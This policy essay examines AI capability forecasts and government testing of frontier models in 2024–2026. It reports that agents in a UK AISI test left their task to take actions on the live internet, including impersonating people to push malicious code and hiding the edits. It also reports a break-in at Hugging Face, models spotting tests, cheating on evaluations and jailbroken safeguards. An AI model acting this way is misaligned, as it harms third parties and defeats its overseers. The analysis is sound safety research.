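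These error bars look less alarming when converted into time. In a March 2026 note, METR said that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of two is 4.3 months of progress, and even the wide range for Opus 4.6 is about 16 months.

The doubling time is also more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while one plausible error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for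 a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time can therefore hide periods when models improved faster or slower than the chart suggests.

A larger difficulty is that most of METR's original tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by automatically rewarding success, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below the standard.

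Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same criticism using data from OpenAI and Google on work done inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon on this work of roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, a gap of just over five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon on real work a year and a half to two years after reaching it on the benchmark, but Naam thinks it is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly reports that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

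This is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will soon replace whole professions, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Unlike an employee, who has to do whatever the job requires, an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model. A computer can also check whether a break-in worked.

The trend may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. A government with its own access would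 have a better basis for deciding which doubling time to use.

### The British measurements

In December 2025, after two years of testing more than 30 models, the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

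December's estimate of an eight-month doubling time soon looked too slow. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that task length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. If the true doubling time was four months, a forecaster using the December estimate would have expected task length to grow 2.8 times in a year instead of 8 times. AISI and METR used different tasks, methods and models, so their agreement that progress sped up is more convincing than either set of numbers alone.

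The change seemed sudden to people defending networks. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). A step change is consistent with steady doubling, as the earlier example of a ten-step attack showed.

### Britain's scenarios for 2030

British officials had also tried to prepare for uncertainty without making forecasts. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, described five possible versions of 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*.

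In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, models were only just moving beyond the generative AI of 2023. Models can already do more than that. In another scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", highly capable open models caused harm through accidents and misuse. Open models with the technical capabilities it described have arrived early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

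The "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" scenario described a system so general that nobody could evaluate it across all its uses. METR's trouble finding hard enough tasks is an early form of that problem. The "AI Wild West" scenario, with many moderately capable systems and a rise in malicious tools, underestimated how capable the models would be but was reasonable about who would have them. The remaining scenario, in which capable but narrow systems disrupt the workforce, is harder to judge. The systems turned out to be general, and Epoch AI's results suggest that they still can't fully replace Epoch's staff.

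The officials gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their scenarios the way the tournament's forecasts were scored. The five scenarios also differed so much that at least one was likely to resemble what happened. They were still useful for checking whether a policy made sense in more than one future. An institute that tests models, for example, would have had plenty to do in most of the scenarios, but would have been largely wasted in the one where AI disappointed.

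### Mathematics in 2026

Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result, which came in a contest for school pupils. Ten months later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. By July, somebody had used Anthropic's Fable to find a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

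People hear more about the problems AI solves than about those it fails to solve, so these results aren't a good guide to what share of open problems it could solve. But they show what it can do at its best, which is what matters for a dangerous ability, since an attacker needs only one working method.

Mathematics also suggests that the next surprises will come where success can be checked automatically. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can train models with automatic rewards, as they can in programming. Much of hacking is similar. Growing a virus is slow, physical and harder to check, and forecasters expected too much progress there. An official who can fund only a few tests should therefore probably worry more about a surprise in hacking than about one in what novices can do in the laboratory.

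The mathematical results changed some people's forecasts for AI in general. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies an even shorter timeline, with superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

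Full automation is a harder standard than expert ability, so Patel and Erdil's forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. They also disagree in substance, and the tournament results are little help in deciding who is right. A government can decide whether to test next month's model for hacking skills without resolving their disagreement about 2040.

### When to test

The uncertainty that governments cited was real, but it was greater for particular abilities than for the general rate of progress. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours to carry out some dangerous attack. Because models are better at some tasks than others, a model might first manage it when its general horizon is anywhere between 10 and 160 hours. That range covers four doublings, or 14 to 17 months at recent rates, so even a forecaster who had the general trend exactly right could not say when in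 that period the ability would appear.

Horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.2 in six months, so tests on fixed dates work poorly if they are far apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. Officials who tested every January and July would have learned of the improvement five months after its release.

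Testing at release avoids that delay, but it has to be quick. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and a government that tested every new model thoroughly would soon run out of staff. It can use the trend to decide which models to test most thoroughly. A model that the trend puts far below a capability threshold may need only a short check, while one within about two doublings of the threshold should get the full test, since forecasts can easily be wrong by that much. Scheduled tests are still useful for released models, because people keep building better tools that increase what those models can do.

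Once testers have found a dangerous skill in a closed model, it is much easier to predict when anyone will be able to download a model with a similar skill. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If testers find a new kind of attack in a closed model released in January, hospitals and software companies should plan to have their defences ready by May.

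## 2024 to 2026: what government tests before release found and missed

Britain founded UK AISI to "minimise surprise". A hospital, for example, can prepare for a new kind of attack only if testers find it first. UK AISI and CAISI have measured models' growing skill at hacking and promptly warned people about it. But in July 2026 UK AISI had a bad surprise from agents it was running itself. There is also little public evidence that either institute's findings changed what companies released.

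### The first joint tests

UK AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That autumn, UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called US AISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes had limited time with each model and did not publish how long. They gave the companies their findings before release and published them 28 days after the upgraded Claude came out and 13 days after o1 did.

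US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that their staff first tried the model on practice tasks, fixed any faulty prompts or software that seemed to be holding it back, and then ran the full tests. In many of these, the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated computer and returned the result, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the target system. The main score counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, since an attacker can also keep trying.

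The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, next to those of the best earlier model in each comparison.

| Tasks | Upgraded Claude | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
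| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are tiny. On the public hacking challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 13 and the best earlier model solved 14. On the 14 apprentice tasks, a gap of seven percentage points was a difference of one task. The same Claude model scored 36% on apprentice tasks in the first exercise and 46% in the second, when there were 13 tasks. Tests this small could have revealed a large jump in hacking skill but not a modest one.

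The tests did reveal one narrow jump, in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the four comparison models could. One of these had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes. o1 solved it in all ten attempts, while the other models failed every time. If the case for early testing is right, we should expect isolated surprises like this.

In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about ordinary laboratory research. The upgraded Claude did much worse than human experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on one, and slightly better on the fifth, which covered DNA and protein sequences and let it use specialist software. US AISI wrote that trials with people doing real laboratory work would be more informative, and the later trial with 153 novices suggests it was right. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results.

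The most worrying results were about safeguards. US AISI got past Claude's safeguards in most cases with publicly known methods, and UK AISI found that it could do so routinely. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw alarming shortcomings in both the biology and the safeguard results. That is fair for the safeguards, but the biology scores were mostly below expert level. Anthropic released the model, which was reasonable on the hacking evidence because weak safeguards matter less when a model has little dangerous ability. The published biology tests could not support the same judgement, since US AISI had not asked about biological weapons.

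Both institutes warned against taking their results as a sign that a model was safe to release. They were especially careful about o1. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add that UK AISI tried only one agent design for hacking and could not say how capable o1 was at its best. UK AISI's hacking tests included only two expert-level tasks and none at the level of state hackers, so o1's 36% score should not be read as a limit on what a determined attacker could do with it.

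### Claude Mythos Preview

In the autumn 2024 test of Claude, every model failed three tasks that UK AISI rated as suitable for a practitioner with at least three years' experience. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

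Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, so UK AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so UK AISI expected it to do better with more.

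The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since no staff defended the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so UK AISI warned that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. That result was out of date within weeks, when UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) that solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave this version to its partners too.

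Epoch AI describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated about Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI results that support the comparison. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what either model can do, because safeguards may have stopped attackers and some attacks take months to come to light. But it counts against the idea that public access to such a model must quickly lead to disaster.

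This evaluation is the strongest point in UK AISI's record. Within a week of the announcement, people outside Anthropic had a government measurement of the model, an account of its limits and advice to install security updates. The advice was useful even to people who would never have access to Mythos Preview, because a rival's model could do nearly as much within weeks. However, UK AISI had not predicted the jump in capability that it measured. The Decoder reported that the newest models were so far off earlier trends and did so well on existing tests that it was unclear whether reliable forecasts were still possible.

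CAISI's record is harder to judge. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total includes tests done after release. NIST says the agreements behind these tests led to "voluntary product improvements" but does not list any. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help criminals. But outsiders can't tell from a count of evaluations how many dangerous abilities CAISI found, or whether it found them before the companies did.

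### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within about an hour.

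They then discovered that in ten of the runs agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteers and posed as several invented people to press one volunteer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

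UK AISI found no lasting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. It also explained how its own choices had contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the monitoring could not block actions in real time. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Government testing is supposed to correct this kind of reliance on old estimates of what models will do.

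It is less clear whether the agent treated the situation as real or as an exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, its recorded reasoning at one point included the conclusion that the software site was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave in an ordinary office, though it is good evidence that the model could plan and sustain a deception against real people.

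Companies had similar accidents. Anthropic found four in its own cyber evaluations, all because of an error in one outside partner's tests, where Claude was told it was offline when it was connected to the internet. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case for early testing was based on the assumption that its main drawbacks were expense and delay. Tests of the most capable models can now also harm third parties, so the drawbacks are modest only if testers contain their agents properly.

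UK AISI responded by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an action in progress, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Restricting internet access makes a test safer but may also make it less sensitive, because an agent that can't download tools may perform worse than it would for a criminal.

UK AISI also based a new test on the accident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, UK AISI placed it in simulations of a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other language models generated the responses to its commands, so it could not reach anything real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI found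 that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, had a more reassuring result. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be correct, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought that Astra reliably kept to its task. Britain argued in 2023 that companies shouldn't mark their own homework. The Astra results are a better argument for outside testing, because even without suspecting OpenAI of cheating, one can see that the outside testers thought of a situation it hadn't tried.

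UK AISI also cautioned that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that the setting was simulated, the figures would overstate the danger in real settings.

### Whether the results changed any decisions

OpenAI published UK AISI's finding and released Astra on the same day. Anthropic had also released the upgraded Claude after both institutes got past its safeguards. There is no well-documented case in which a finding by UK AISI or CAISI led a company to cancel a model.

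Government testers have had more influence on repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it found these flaws in the released version, after customers had been exposed. The repair was valuable, but it supports continuing to test after release more than it supports testing beforehand.

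Companies' own tests have changed larger decisions. Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out a danger. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it introduced stronger filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Without clear test results for earlier models, Anthropic would have had no basis for treating this one differently.

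Astra is a second example. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to break a widely used browser. Experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break the official version. OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold and delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. It also strengthened its safeguards and at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Tests were only part of the reason for the delay, as OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, which was not a planned test.

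OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, until it had set stricter safety requirements. It restarted a large one on 28 August. The company was evidently willing to lose several weeks, but nobody knows whether it would accept a longer delay if a rival were about to take its customers.

Companies have an advantage over government testers because they can test during training, when changes are easier to make, and the people who receive the results can act on them. Government testers usually arrive close to the launch and can only advise. Their work can still be useful. Some of their advice may have led to product changes that no company has announced, and a warning can help hospitals or software firms even if the developer changes nothing. But the public record contains little evidence for the argument that government testing would keep dangerous models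 off the market.

### Why testers miss abilities

Weak elicitation is the best-documented reason. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, cites results from ARC Prize, which tests how models deal with unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63% with one version of the software connecting it to the test and 99% with another. If there had been a threshold at 80%, the choice of software would have decided whether the model crossed it.

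Results varied similarly in hacking tests of Astra. In tests by Irregular, a security company, it succeeded against real browsers and phones but never against a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own experts let it use up to 64 helper agents, it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The comparison is imperfect because the targets were different, but OpenAI's larger effort may well explain part of the gap.

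UK AISI responds to this problem in two main ways. It gives models much larger computing budgets than it used to, because it found that the usual caps on computing affect both a model's score and how fast the field seems to be improving. It also gives hints. In 2024, if a model failed a task, testers would sometimes describe the flaw it had missed and see whether it could do the rest. A model that needs one hint is much closer to a dangerous ability than one that needs ten, although both score zero without help.

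When testing windows are short, testers can easily miss things a model does only occasionally. The table shows how often they would see no successes, assuming that attempts are independent.

| True success rate | Missed in 1 attempt | Missed in 10 attempts | Missed in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3% | Almost never |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

The top row matches Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones. Ten attempts revealed that ability, which a single attempt would probably have missed. The bottom row matches Astra's two attacks in 500 runs under explicit instructions, which testers would most likely have missed even with 100 runs. Low rates still matter after release, when customers may run a model millions of times. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra, and full-speed access for two of them.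 UK AISI has published software that stops a test once the result is clear and uses the saved computing power on tests that are still unclear. This helps when computing power is short, but less when the launch is only days away.

Some models also recognise tests, which can make them look safer or weaker than they are. Apollo found that at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples. Because of this and the short window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent inside a sealed computer on its research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and identified a staff member despite some countermeasures. Using real systems can make a test more convincing, but it can also be dangerous, as UK AISI's accident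 in July showed.

Tests also miss abilities they don't cover, and better elicitation cannot fix that. In 2024 UK AISI listed nine areas of hacking but did not test three of them in the joint exercises. One of the three was social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, which the agent used against real software volunteers in July 2026.

Both joint reports of 2024 also predicted that users would find ways to get better performance from the models after release. In response, the institutes planned further tests after release, and CAISI's agreements with developers provide for such tests. Repeated tests can detect later improvements only after someone has made them.

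These weaknesses multiply. Suppose that testers look for 90% of dangerous abilities, that their methods draw out 80% of those, that the model performs at its real level 90% of the time, and that in 80% of cases the ability is already present before users add new tools. If these are independent, testers will catch 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 52%, of the dangerous abilities. Although each figure is at least 80%, the test as a whole is far less sensitive than the 80% in the earlier worked example, and worth correspondingly less.

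Tests can also overstate a model's ability. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different, already public flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that too, so the first result had not been badly misleading. Testers can catch most such errors by reading the record of each attempt, but when a model fails, the record rarely shows whether it could have succeeded.

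Even a perfect test before public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company. OpenAI's staff were using Astra before the public could, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff may use it, then restricts its use for an initial period and monitors everything it does with tools. UK AISI wrote after its own accident that harm may increasingly come from capable agents in research settings, without any malicious user. The Shepparton News noted in its coverage of the incident that UK AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, so it can examine such models early only if the companies let it.

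## 2025 and 2026: how the United States changed its reasons for testing

CAISI's tests also depend on voluntary agreements. The tests continued under a president who scrapped most of his predecessor's AI policy, but officials changed their reasons for testing. In 2025, they wanted to know what foreign rivals would soon have. In 2026, after a model proved able to break into networks, they set a secret threshold for hacking skills and began to influence who got new models and when.

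### Testing to see what rivals will soon have

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to report their training plans and red-team results to the Commerce Department, a requirement that had lasted less than 15 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and those agreements continued.

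In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. His argument was about the drawbacks of caution, and someone who fully agreed with it could still want to know what the next model would be able to do.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took roughly that position. In May 2025 he said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre's mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That is narrower than Britain's aim of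 minimising surprise, but testers looking for known dangers can still find something unexpected, as they did in 2024 with o1's skill at cryptography.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, gave a new reason for testing. The plan argued that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI was to evaluate American models together with their developers, and to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models. The plan also acknowledged that these models are hard to predict because people don't understand them well, but it treated this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and recommended more research.

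British testers depended on the developer to act on their results. The preview argument avoids that problem because, if the aim is to prepare for Chinese models, the people who have to act are those who run American networks, and they can use the results even if the developer does nothing. But someone has to tell them the results, and they need time to respond. The gap between closed and open-weight models is four to seven months, which is enough time to repair a browser but far too little to replace a power grid's control systems. The argument also does not justify testing for accidents, such as an agent ignoring its instructions, since these involve no adversary.

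### Mythos and the order that Trump dropped

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking skills, which UK AISI's tests soon confirmed. Wingrove and Metz (2026) recount in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. By early May the White House was looking for ways to let federal agencies use Mythos despite this designation.

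The White House's cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. One source said this work had begun before Mythos, so the model probably sped up a change that some officials already wanted. Economic advisers worried that tests would complicate releases, while security officials worried about a major AI-enabled attack. Axios noted that many of the ideas had been in the order that Trump revoked.

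On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Action Plan, so five leading American developers now gave the government early access. Meta was not among them. According to NIST, the agreements let CAISI test models on classified systems and bring in experts from other agencies. Classified testing matters most for weapons, because officials can ask a model questions that they could not show to its developer.

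Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, an online law journal. Trump was due to sign an order on testing on 21 May, and the White House had already invited company heads to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

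Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order. The main change was that the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of tasks models can do grows by about 17% in 30 days and 61% in 90, so the longer wait would have been much harder on a company whose rivals kept releasing models. Thirty days is still generous for the testers, given that Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

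### Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order opens with praise for light regulation, then states that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". Biden had written about AI's opacity and complexity, but Trump's order has no such passage.

Section 2 is about defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Officials were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Section 3 covers testing:

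| Clause | What it provides for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a), benchmark | A classified process for measuring hacking skills, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model" | Which skills count and how high the threshold is |
| 3(a), decision | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials | Whether a developer can appeal |
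| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered | What happens if a developer doesn't ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | The government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do | How long the public then has to wait |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together | Who qualifies |
| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing | Whether officials may stop a model under another law |

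The last clause only stops officials from using Section 3 to create a licensing system. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing anyway unless a statute already allowed it or Congress passed a new one. That may well be right about a general licensing system, but the Commerce Department already had export-control powers, and ten days later it used them against two models.

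Mythos had already shown a dangerous ability, so the order did not need the old argument that nobody can say what the next model will do. That demonstration justified building a system for tests. It is a stronger basis for policy than uncertainty, and it answers critics who wanted proof of a danger before the government acted. Uncertainty is still the reason to run each test, because Mythos showed only what one company's model could do in April. Officials who want to know about a model due in July have to test that one too.

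Relying on a demonstration also narrows the system's scope. The threshold concerns only hacking, the field in which a model had alarmed officials. CAISI also tests models in biology and chemistry, but no result in those fields would make a model "covered".

### A threshold that developers can't see

A classified threshold has advantages. Developers can't train a model to score just below a threshold they don't know, and foreign governments can't learn from it which abilities worry the NSA. Officials can also change it quickly as models improve.

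The disadvantages mostly concern models that don't exist yet. A company can tell before training whether its model will cross a computing threshold, but not whether it will cross a secret threshold for hacking skills. The order lets a developer ask about a model under development, but by then the company has spent much of the money needed to build it. Developers also can't easily prepare safeguards for a threshold they don't know. Outsiders can't check whether officials moved the threshold to spare one company or catch another.

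De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following the model of export control, where officials have for decades published simple limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, but keep the test secret. This would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy, although a published limit would give some developers a target to stay just under.

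Officials have not taken this route. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but did not explain how the government would report results or what it would measure (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. Large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers had mostly been left out (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

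That makes the secrecy hard to defend. If the largest developers already know the rules, keeping them from smaller ones gives the largest a head start and doesn't prevent companies from training to the test.

CAISI may also have become less open. A few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. But NIST lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so any ban did not cover every model. Publishing results only for Chinese models would fit the Action Plan's focus on rivals, but American hospitals and banks would lose the kind of public warning that UK AISI gave about Mythos Preview.

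### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The restriction of 12 June barred foreign nationals from two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable 5 had been released to the public with safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was meant for a limited group of organisations working on defence. The Commerce Department imposed the restriction because it feared that users could get around the safeguards.

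Anthropic replied that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfectly resistant. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Wingrove and Metz). On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress", and he allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Fable 5 stayed restricted for a few more days. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted 19 days.

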